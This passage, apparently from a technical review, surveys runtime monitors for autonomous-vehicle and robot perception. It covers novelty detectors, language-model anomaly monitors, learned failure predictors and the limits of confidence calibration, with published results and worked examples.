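A nearest-neighbor detector using a segmentation network's own features let through 78% of the lost-cargo images. A network of the same type as the best detector's, but trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, let through 44%. But broader training didn't always help. In heavy artificial fog, a smaller network from the CLIP family, trained on captioned pictures, let through 53% of the images, while its ImageNet counterpart let through 25%.

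These are strong results for detectors that had no examples of the failures, but the threshold also rejects 5% of familiar images. At 10 frames a second, a car that reacts to single frames would have a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. The car also has to run another large network.

A detector can also learn to recognize the wrong thing. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it reached an AUROC of about 1.0. But the clean and damaged roads came from different collections, with different cameras and locations, and the researchers concluded that the detector was largely separating the collections. It also raised false alarms on lane markings. Keser and colleagues' near-perfect results on street scenes from India deserve the same caution, since images from a new country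 differ in far more than the objects on the road.

Results on robots are weaker, partly because the test was harder. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether unfamiliar features predict that a robot will fail its task. The robot's policy, the network that turns images and instructions into movements, was π0.5, which succeeded 40.3% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and on failures, and guessing scores 0.5. On tasks seen in training, a Mahalanobis detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 and a nearest-neighbor detector reached 0.54. On new tasks, they scored 0.61 and 0.70, respectively.

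Taking the features from the policy itself may help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does so on the grounds that novelty in those features is a better sign of failure than novelty in the raw image. This ties the detector to one model, whereas Keser and colleagues' method works without access to the perception network.

### Familiar objects in misleading scenes

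A Tesla once followed a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and its display showed a stream of traffic lights flying past. Other cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies, in which every object is familiar but the combination misleads the system. Detecting a traffic light on the truck is arguably correct, so a monitor that looks only for detection errors would miss the problem.

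Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt these scenes in a driving simulator, where the scenes made the car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of items such as "traffic light on a truck." A language model then reasoned about whether any item could cause the car to make a mistake.

This monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, compared with 48% for a Mahalanobis detector and 30% for a measure of the object detector's uncertainty. It also raised a false alarm on 22% of normal observations, or about one every 2.3 seconds. The scoring generously counted a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view as a catch. Many of the mistakes began with the object detector, which sometimes described real stop signs as pictures on billboards. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies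 and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

The language model could not replace the other detectors. In ordinary scenes, it caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while the uncertainty measure caught 80% with a similar rate of false alarms. The language model can miss these mistakes because a wrong list of objects can still describe a plausible street.

Speed is the other difficulty. At every step, AESOP uses a language model only to turn the list of objects into features, which it compares with stored ones, so it doesn't have to wait for a written answer. If this check finds an anomaly, a slower model judges whether it is dangerous and helps choose a fallback. The table compares two versions of the fast check with two newer monitors that use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The tests differ too much to rank the monitors, but the delays are informative.

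| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on normal cases | Time per decision | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP with MPNet, a small language model | 69% | 5% | 0.03 s | 0.6 m |
| AESOP with Mistral, a larger one | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s | 6 m |
| Runwal and colleagues | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s | 10 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s | 938 m |

AESOP's accuracies assume correct object lists, and its times leave out the 0.025 seconds the object detector needs. Written reasoning took much longer. GPT-4, queried over the internet, took 19 seconds on average, during which the car would travel almost 380 m.

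Runwal and colleagues' half-second figure comes from a model with 7 billion parameters running on a powerful desktop graphics card. They tested it on clips from Britain's hazard perception test for learner drivers. The model made a decision every 2 seconds, using five frames spread over 5 seconds. A hazard that appeared just after one decision could therefore go undetected for longer than the car's 2-second time budget. The researchers propose running the model once or twice a second, which would shorten this delay.

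They also set a goal that at least 80% of alarms should be correct, and counted it as met based on a test with still images of damaged roads. On video, only 38% were correct. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits with NF4 cut the share of hazards caught on video from 77% to 11%. The model's overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%, because it called almost everything normal and most of the clips were normal. On still images, the 4-bit version had done no worse than an 8-bit version, so that test did not reveal the problem.

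*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) looks for anomalies in how the car responds to a scene. A model uses the early part of a video to predict what a good driver should do, then compares the prediction with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard counts as an anomaly, but driving past it doesn't. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of anomalies, up from 54% when the same model judged the whole video in one step.

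In a variant of the test with similar overall results, the method caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. The method also needs the car's response as input and took a median of 47 seconds on a data-center chip, so it is currently more useful for reviewing recorded drives than for preventing a crash.

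### Does unfamiliar mean unreliable?

Most of these detectors are based on the assumption that a perception system is more likely to be wrong when its input is unusual. Keser and colleagues found some support for this when they ran a segmentation network trained on German streets on street scenes from India. When they kept only the quarter of images that their detector rated most familiar, the average overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. But this modest gain required discarding three quarters of the images, many of which the network must have labeled about as well as the ones they kept.

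Something unfamiliar can also be harmless. In one AESOP test, a drone was about to land on a red box when its fast check raised an alarm about a keyboard on the ground, because it had no stored example of one. The keyboard was far from the landing spot, and the slower language model correctly let the drone land. A system with only the fast check would have abandoned a safe landing.

The opposite case, in which perception fails on a familiar scene, is more dangerous. If the network misses a pedestrian in an ordinary coat in daylight, a novelty detector raises no alarm and the car keeps going.

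Elhafsi and colleagues saw both problems when they simulated a robot arm putting colored blocks into bowls. An autoencoder raised an alarm in 24% of trials with an extra object that looked nothing like the blocks, such as a honey dipper. When the extra object resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, it raised an alarm in 51% of trials, about as often as a coin toss would. The arm sometimes grabbed the spatula. Even with no extra object, in a task it had trained on, the arm failed about 30% of the time. A perfect novelty detector would have missed all of those failures, so catching them requires a monitor that learns where this particular model goes wrong.

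## Training a second model to predict perception errors

Introspective perception predicts a perception system's errors directly instead of looking for unusual input. Engineers collect recordings of the system succeeding and failing, then train a separate model, called a failure predictor, to estimate which is more likely on new input. For example, a failure predictor for a pedestrian detector estimates the chance that the detector will miss a pedestrian, without having to locate pedestrians itself.

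### Building a failure predictor

For the example car, the first step is to define an error that fits the task, such as "at least one person in the car's path within 50 m has no matching detection." The predictor learns whatever this definition measures. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) points out that earlier monitors learned to predict a detection score averaged over object categories, which can hide a single missed object. *LFA* counts a frame as faulty if the detector misses even one object.

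To train the predictor, someone can label perception failures by hand, but this is slow, and labels from one environment may be of little use in another. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes two ways for robots to label their own recordings. If a few cars in a fleet carry an expensive lidar, software can compare the camera's estimates with the lidar's and mark large differences as errors. The trained predictor can then run on cars without that lidar.

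The other way to label errors is to check agreement over time, which needs no extra sensor. Suppose the car detects a pedestrian standing at the roadside 15 m ahead, after missing the same person at 35 m. At 20 m/s, the car covered those 20 m in one second, so the software can go back and mark the ten frames from that second as misses. The labeling happens after the drive, so the software can be far too slow for use on the road.

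Keser and Knoll train the predictor on images that the detector has not trained on, since a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. They also weight each faulty frame by the number of correct frames divided by the number of faulty ones. If one frame in ten is faulty, each faulty frame counts nine times as much as a correct one. Without this weighting, the predictor could do well by calling every frame correct.

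Giving faulty frames extra weight in training inflates the predictor's scores. With a weight of 9, a frame that scores 0.5 has only about a 10% chance of being faulty, because training has multiplied the odds by nine. The engineer therefore has to calibrate the predictor by comparing its scores with actual error rates on separate recordings and rescaling the scores to match.

A predictor can rank cases well by risk of error and still give poor probabilities. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) tested whether a detector's internal features help identify its wrong detections. Using these features improved the ranking in 15 of 16 test conditions, but improved the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) in only 4. Good ranking is enough for a simple alarm threshold, but a planner that weighs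 risk against delay needs accurate probabilities.

Finally, the machine has to act on the score. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, describes two uses for an alert. The alert can start a minimum risk maneuver in a car that needs no human backup, or hand control to the driver in a car that does.

### The forest drone

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a flying robot with a learned failure predictor. The predictor builds on a 2014 classifier by Zhang and colleagues that predicted from an image whether a vision system would fail on it.

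The drone flew through dense forest at 1.5 m/s, using one forward-facing camera to avoid trees. Software estimated depth by comparing successive pictures, then evaluated 78 possible paths, each 5 m long. It made an error when it judged a blocked path clear or a clear path blocked. During data collection, the researchers mounted a stereo camera next to the single camera and ran both systems. They treated the stereo result as the truth and labeled each picture with the share of paths that the single-camera system had judged correctly.

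This produced 60,000 labeled pictures from summer and winter, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The researchers kept continuous stretches of video together when they split the data, because a random split would have put nearly identical neighboring frames in both sets and made the test too easy.

The predictor used one network for single pictures and another for the motion between pictures. It produced a score from 0 to 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and moved across the camera's field of view for three seconds, in varying directions and without turning, until its pictures became reliable again. The researchers designed this maneuver by hand to address two known weaknesses of the depth software, pure rotation and bad exposure.

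With the predictor, the drone flew about 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 m/s. It did worse without the predictor, especially where the trees were densest. The improvement comes from the predictor and the maneuver together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Individual alarms were also hard to judge because the test flights had no ground truth. The images that triggered alarms included overexposed scenes, fast rotations and open ground, which was absent from the training data.

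### The error-versus-rejection curve

Daftry and colleagues also tested the predictor on recorded images, using a curve that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. They sorted the images by predicted reliability, rejected the least reliable ones, and plotted the average error on the rest against the share rejected.

Suppose nine of ten pictures have a depth error of 0.5 m and the tenth has an error of 5.5 m, so the average is 1 m. The average falls to 0.5 m if the predictor rejects the worst picture and rises to 1.06 m if it rejects any other. Random rejection leaves the average at 1 m over many attempts, so a useless predictor produces a flat line.

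The baseline was the depth software's own uncertainty, averaged over the pixels. The failure predictor did better even though it used only the pictures. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other ways of estimating depth. One was less accurate, and its own uncertainty was close to useless, but the predictor still worked well. The researchers suggest combining the predictor with the depth software's own uncertainty where there is enough computing time for both.

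The curve doesn't show how much rejecting frames disrupts driving, which depends on when the rejections happen. With the same curve, the example car might reject 10% of its frames by losing one frame every second, which it can easily compensate for, or by losing six consecutive minutes of every hour.

### From image patches to routes

A single error score for a whole image can stop a robot because of a puddle outside its path. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) instead predicted errors for small image patches. They drove a wheeled robot 1.4 km through buildings and outdoors with a stereo camera and a Kinect depth camera. For points on the ground ahead, they compared whether the stereo system and the Kinect each detected an obstacle. This gave about 6 million patches in four classes: correctly detected obstacles, correctly detected free space, falsely detected obstacles and missed obstacles.

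The predictor also estimated its own uncertainty. Dropping the 30% of cases with the highest uncertainty raised its accuracy from about 90% to over 96%. Grouping the patches with predicted errors revealed two main causes: reflections or glare, and the dark edges at the bottom of walls. An engineer could use this information to improve the obstacle detector.

Many perception errors do no harm, so *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich et al., 2021) adds a second stage that uses the patches flagged by the first to predict whether the robot will crash or get stuck. Crashes are too rare to provide much training data, but the first stage can learn from small depth errors, which are common.

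The robot's map consists of places joined by segments, each with a probability of failure p. Whenever the robot drives a segment, the software updates the odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × odds predicted from the images / starting odds

If a segment's failure probability p starts at 1%, its odds are 1/99. Suppose the predictor then estimates a 50% chance of failure from the images, which is odds of 1. The segment's failure probability rises to 50% after the first pass, and the same prediction on a second pass raises it to 99%. The planner then chooses the route with the lowest expected cost, including the time to recover from failures. The formula treats each pass as independent evidence, so a predictor that makes the same mistake about a shiny floor twice can cause the planner to avoid a safe corridor.

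The researchers compared this planner with one that counted past failures on each segment:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on a building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% |

A robot that relies on failure counts has to fail at a place before it can avoid it, so prediction plausibly has an advantage. But the tests on real robots were small, and the difference in the maze was only three tasks.

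Failure prediction can also improve the estimate itself. In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas applied it to ORB-SLAM, a program that tracks a robot's position by matching visual landmarks between images. They used agreement over time to measure each match's error, and trained a network to predict which parts of an image would produce bad matches, such as the robot's own moving shadow. The program then gave matches from those parts less weight. In tests on a college campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 m to 621 m.

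The gain depended on the difficulty of the scene. On KITTI, a standard collection of street recordings, the original program never lost track, and the average position error was 0.77% with or without the predictor. In two simulated drives with fast turns, the predictor caused more tracking failures because the program discarded unreliable landmarks and could not find enough others to replace them.

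### Predicting missed objects

A missed object is especially hard to predict from a detector's output, because there may be no low-confidence box to examine. But the detector's internal activations may still contain a trace of the object. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) used this to find missed traffic signs. The detector missed 25% of the signs in a Belgian test set, but in most cases some activations were still high where the sign was. The monitor looked for such areas wherever the detector had reported nothing, then used a classifier to separate missed signs from areas active for other reasons.

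When the monitor was set to catch 80% of the signs the detector missed, 90% of its alarms were correct, compared with 49% for a classifier given only the image patches. In simulated fog, the figures fell to 76.5% and 26%. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold was a poor substitute because, in fog or rain, the detector would have had to accept every candidate to miss as few signs as it did in clear weather.

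A carmaker that buys a detector may not have access to its activations. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to predict missed objects without access to the detector's internals.

Many later monitors assess each frame as a whole and don't locate the missed object. Keser and Knoll's monitor, LFA, takes input from four layers of the detector's network and learns how much weight to give each. They tested it with two common detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger dataset with more varied weather and lighting. The table compares LFA with a simpler monitor that uses only the last layer.

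| Test | LFA's AUROC | Faulty frames LFA missed | Faulty frames the simpler monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.91 | 21% | 6% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 13% | 33% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% | 4% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in every test, but in the first test it missed more than three times as many faulty frames as the simpler monitor. This can happen because AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a car has to use a single threshold. The 3% in the last row came with false alarms, which the reported scores imply were about 31% of all alarms in that test.

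Lidar results are weaker. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second drives. A frame counted as faulty if the detector missed a road user up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, which happened in about 15% of test frames. The monitor summarizes the detector's activations with a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when using a single frame.

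The last column below follows from the reported rates and the share of faulty frames:

| Faulty frames caught | Correct frames that raise a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

An alarm on every frame would be correct 15% of the time, so the last row is only slightly better than having no monitor. When set to catch 99% of errors, every version the researchers tested raised false alarms on more than 90% of correct frames. They therefore recommend TRIM as a supporting signal, not as an alarm on its own. TRIM adds only about a millisecond per frame to the detector's running time.

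TRIM could also predict faulty frames 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones, with an AUROC of 0.687. The researchers note that persistent errors may explain part of this result, since an object that the detector misses now may still be missing from its output 1.5 seconds later. The result therefore doesn't establish that TRIM can warn before a failure begins. Such a warning would be very useful for the example car, which has 2 seconds to react to a failure.

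### Failures missing from the training data

The main objection to failure predictors is that they learn only the failures in their training data and may fail on the same inputs as the main system. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam et al., 2022) traced missed objects to the parts of the detector that had failed. The causes differed significantly between standard image collections and robot deployments, so a predictor trained on the standard collections may learn the wrong warning signs for a robot.

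In the path planning study, the predictor correctly identified both kinds of navigation failure more than 70% of the time in a new environment. Most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. Rabiee and Biswas found a milder effect when they moved a depth network from a simulated city to a neighborhood new to both the network and its predictor. The predictor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Using disagreement among three depth networks as the warning scored 0.72 in both places, but the predictor was about 15 times faster and its probabilities matched the actual errors better in both.

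The labels can also create blind spots. If the camera and the lidar both miss a glass door, the software labels the frame as correct. Checking for agreement over time has a similar gap, because a detector that misses a person at every distance produces no disagreement to record.

Rabiee and Biswas reply that the two models have different tasks, even when they receive the same image. Recognizing that a picture is too dark for judging distance is easier than judging the distance. This is a good answer for darkness, glare and reflections, where the picture lacks the necessary information. It is much less convincing for the pedestrian in an ordinary coat, whom the detector misses even though the picture is clear. The predictor can catch that miss only if the detector's mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

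Some patterns seem to carry over to new places. The missed-sign monitor trained on Belgian roads did equally well on German ones, with 91% of its alarms correct. In the path planning study, a network trained to predict navigation failures directly from images matched the two-stage design in familiar surroundings but did much worse in new ones, so learning about perception errors first apparently helped.

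Robots can also keep collecting labeled errors wherever they work, which narrows the gap between the training data and the conditions they operate in. But a robot has no such data on its first day in a new city, and Rahman and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that these monitors need training data relevant to where they will operate. Updating the main model also changes its errors, so the predictor needs at least some retraining after each update.

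An engineer can run a novelty detector alongside the predictor, so that the car drives more cautiously on unfamiliar input even when the predicted chance of error is low. The two together still miss mistakes on ordinary scenes that resemble none of the recorded failures.

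## Why confidence scores miss errors the model is sure about

Training a failure predictor requires recordings of past failures. The car's networks already attach a confidence to nearly every answer, such as "pedestrian, 94%," so the simplest monitor raises an alarm when that number is low. This catches the many wrong answers that come with low confidence, but it misses errors a network makes at 99% confidence, which can happen for several unrelated reasons.

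### How a network produces a confidence

A classifier first computes a score f for each class, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(f_k / T) / Σ_r e^(f_r / T)

The largest of these numbers is the confidence. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. In temperature scaling, an engineer tries different values of T on labeled images that the network has not trained on, and keeps the one that makes the confidences best match how often the network is right. For example, if "car" scores 4 and "pedestrian" scores 0, the confidence in "car" falls from 98% at T = 1 to 88% at T = 2, but the answer is still "car".

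Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, for example when a pedestrian stands in deep shadow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, for example when a network trained only outdoors receives an indoor picture. Training on indoor pictures would fix the second problem, but no training can restore detail the camera never recorded. Rabiee and Biswas therefore stress that a planner has to allow for aleatoric uncertainty.

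When the output is a number, such as a distance, a network can learn to output a variance alongside it, which covers the noise. To measure lack of knowledge, engineers usually compare several versions of the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time. A deep ensemble trains the same design several times from different random starting weights and runs all the copies. In both cases:

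total variance = average of the versions' own variances + variance of their estimates

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a stopped car as 30, 32 and 34 m, each with a standard deviation of 3 m. The noise contributes 9 m² to the variance and the disagreement between the networks contributes 2.7 m², so the total standard deviation is 3.4 m.

The extra runs take a lot of computation. The depth experiments in *UfM* (2026) used ensembles of ten networks, which would mean 100 network passes a second for each camera on the example car. An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs the noise variance and a second number that acts like a count of the examples supporting the answer. Dividing the variance by this count gives the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. But the network also learned to produce this count from its training data, so the count won't necessarily fall when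 an image is unfamiliar.

### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax confidence depends on how far one class's score is above the others, not on how well any class fits the input. Scores of 6 and 2 give a confidence of 98%, and so do scores of −6 and −10, even though the second pair reflects little evidence for either class. A model with no category for dogs can therefore label a dog "pedestrian" with high confidence.

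Confidence can even rise as the input becomes less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks made of ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly. An input that keeps moving in one direction away from the training data eventually enters a region it never leaves. The class whose score grows fastest there pulls further ahead of the others, and its confidence approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, provided no two class scores change in exactly the same way within a region.

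A toy network with one input shows the effect. It has learned to tell cars from pedestrians by their width x in meters, using examples between 0.5 and 2 m wide:

car score = 2 × max(0, x − 1)
pedestrian score = 2 × max(0, 1 − x)

| Object | Car score | Confidence in "car" at T = 1 | At T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 1.6 | 83% | 60% |
| Wide load, 3 m | 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Fallen tree, 10 m | 18 | over 99.99999% | 99% |

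The network gives the tree a higher confidence score for "car" than it gives the actual car. Raising the temperature lowers all three scores but keeps them in the same order, so any threshold that accepts the car also accepts the tree.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and an image can't move away from the training data forever. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks keeps confidence low on inputs far from the training data, but it doesn't show that a road camera will record such an input. As a partial remedy, the researchers added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same confidence on them. This lowered its confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, and left accuracy on the original task about the same.

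### Networks that make the same mistake

An ensemble gives a warning only when its members disagree. Suppose each of three networks misses 5% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, all three would miss one in 8,000 pedestrians. But the networks learn from the same images and labels, so a person who is hard for one to detect is probably hard for the others. If their misses overlapped completely, all three would miss one in 20 pedestrians, and the ensemble would give no warning because its members agreed.

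In the simulated depth test by Rabiee and Biswas, disagreement among three networks predicted errors about as well as a failure predictor did, but only after calibration. The test covered both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and a pixel counted as a failure if its depth was off by more than 1 m. Each method used three networks or three dropout runs to calculate a standard deviation σ for every pixel. The researchers converted σ into the probability that a normally distributed error would exceed 1 m:

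p(failure) = 1 − erf( 1 / (σ√2) )

With σ = 0.3 m, this is about 0.1%. It passes 50% only when σ reaches about 1.5 m.

Each method was tested with and without calibration. The recall figures below appear to be averages of the recall on failures and the recall on correct pixels. If so, a method that never predicts a failure scores 0.50.

| Method | Recall in the training city | Recall in a new neighborhood |
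|---|---|---|
| Dropout, uncalibrated | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Dropout, calibrated | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble, calibrated | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Without calibration, dropout predicted almost no failures in either place, and the ensemble did no better in the new neighborhood. The ensemble's networks presumably often produced nearly the same depth even when it was more than 1 m off.

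To calibrate the ensemble, the researchers used the training data to tune a single constant, a variance added to every pixel's total. Adding the same constant everywhere cannot change which pixels have the highest uncertainty, so the ensemble members' disagreement must already have separated good pixels from bad ones fairly well, and only its size was wrong. An engineer who uses an ensemble without calibrating it could easily conclude that it is useless or, worse, that the perception system never fails.

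### Missed objects have no score

An object detector outputs only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If it discards the box around a pedestrian, or never proposes a box there, a monitor that reads its output has no score to check for that pedestrian.

This kind of error seems to matter more when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street images, tuned its confidence thresholds on similar images, and tested it on a different collection. Most of its errors on the new images were missed objects.

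Networks that label every pixel always produce a score, but it may be a high score for the wrong label. If the pedestrian's coat blends into the asphalt, the network may label its pixels "road" with 97% confidence. An ensemble does better if at least one member detects the person, because a box that only one network reports is a warning. If every member misses the person, a monitor needs another signal, such as the internal activations that the missed-sign detector used.

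### Calibration is an average

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts N answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share that is correct, and averages the differences, weighted by the size n of each group:

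ECE = Σ (n_s / N) × | share correct_s − average confidence_s |

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average.

A detector can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it reports 1,000 objects, each at 90% confidence, and 900 of the reports are correct. Its ECE is zero. But 950 of the reports came in daylight, where 874 were correct (92%), and 50 came on rainy nights, where only 26 were correct (52%) even though the detector's confidence was still 90%. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that calibration can vary in this way by class, object size and image region.

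Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a score can be used to find errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives the same probabilities for every input. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

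One remedy for subgroups is to measure them separately. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) groups recorded images by weather, type of street, time of day and properties such as contrast, then calculates how often the perception system is wrong in each group, with a margin for sampling error. The margin is wide for rare conditions. With only 50 detections from rainy nights, a measured accuracy of 52% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The method covers only conditions that someone thought to record.

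### Calibration when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues ran a large early comparison of confidence methods on altered inputs. They trained classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on versions altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A quarter of the 80 alterations produced an ECE at or above the figure in the last column.

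| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

All the methods got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well for mild changes to the inputs and much less well for strong ones. The ensemble did best under these changes, and five networks were enough for most of its advantage, but its confidence was still off by 11 points or more for a quarter of the changes. On a separate dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than the unscaled model.

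Those were image classifiers from 2019, but later work on detectors shows a similar problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also describes a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with artificial fog. They recalibrated the detectors by fitting a curve from confidence to actual performance. This made the confidence scores more accurate, but the detectors still located objects less accurately in fog. A calibrated score of 60% is useful to a planner, but the box it belongs to may still be in the wrong place.

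Recalibration also needs labeled examples from the new conditions, which a car entering its first snowstorm doesn't have. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods for recalibrating without such labels still relied on the original data and overestimated the model's accuracy in the new conditions.

Vision-language models can write another kind of confidence score as part of their answer. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested general and driving-specific models on clean and corrupted images. Accuracy and the reliability of these scores did not always change together, and no model did consistently well across accuracy, calibration and AUROC.

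The confidence a model writes may also have little to do with the reasoning that precedes it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to give separate confidences for what is in the image and for the reasoning about it, then combines the two with a formula that gives more weight to the lower one. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how the visual confidence responds to changes in parts of the model's written analysis. It stayed almost the same in 64% to 73% of cases in an 8-billion-parameter model without the *VL-Calibration* training, and in 70% to 79% after it. The training had not tied the confidence more closely to the analysis, so a planner shouldn't treat the number as a second check of the image.

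### What theory rules out

No training method can produce a detector that works on every kind of unfamiliar input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 work on proving when detection cannot be learned. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on ordinary examples, given enough of them, comes close to the best available detector for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar data under consideration.

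If ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can occur in any combination, detection is not learnable, because the two can overlap. A gray patch on the road might be a shadow or a gray tarpaulin that produces the same pixels. Whether to raise an alarm depends on how common tarpaulins are, which can't be learned from ordinary examples.

Excluding overlap does not solve the problem. A second theorem shows that detection is still not learnable under three assumptions about the set of detectors from which the algorithm chooses:

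- For any input, at least one detector in the set would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as ordinary.
- The set has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can sort into ordinary and unfamiliar in every possible way.

Neural networks generally meet these assumptions when their inputs can take any value. The theorem doesn't apply to digital images, because there are only finitely many of them. But a color image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers. In the simplest finite case, learning requires a network that can represent nearly every possible rule for sorting all such images, which is far beyond any real network.

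Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible without the limit on VC dimension. But they also proved that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always stay at least a fixed distance from ordinary ones, although the number of examples needed may have no limit known in advance. This fits the earlier fog results, in which the best detector built on a large vision model caught heavy artificial fog far more reliably than light fog.

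These theorems are about unfamiliar inputs, so they don't rule out learning to catch a model's mistakes on ordinary images, for which engineers can collect labeled examples. They also concern what an algorithm can guarantee across a whole range of cases, so a particular detector may still work very well in snow. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors, as the comparison of 19 detectors on handwritten digits also suggested.

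### Where confidence scores work

Confidence scores are still useful, mostly on inputs close to the training data. In the driving simulations with billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights, the object detector's uncertainty revealed most of its mistakes in ordinary scenes, while the language model usually missed those mistakes. Tuning a single constant made the depth ensemble useful even in a neighborhood that was new to it. In the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half and added almost no computation while driving.

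Newer methods try to extend these gains to changed conditions. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the confidence of camera and lidar detectors according to how unusual their internal features are, much as a distance-based detector would. It was better calibrated than sampling methods and standard recalibration on both normal and corrupted driving data. For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging confidence over several rewordings of an instruction consistently reduced calibration error. But the image is the same for every rewording, so if the robot's vision network misses an object, the average can be as misleading as a single score.

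On the example car, a low score is a good reason to slow down or check another sensor. But a high score shouldn't cancel an alarm from another monitor, because the network can give a fallen tree a high score, and the pedestrian it missed has no score.

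## Comparing camera, lidar and radar with one another and over time

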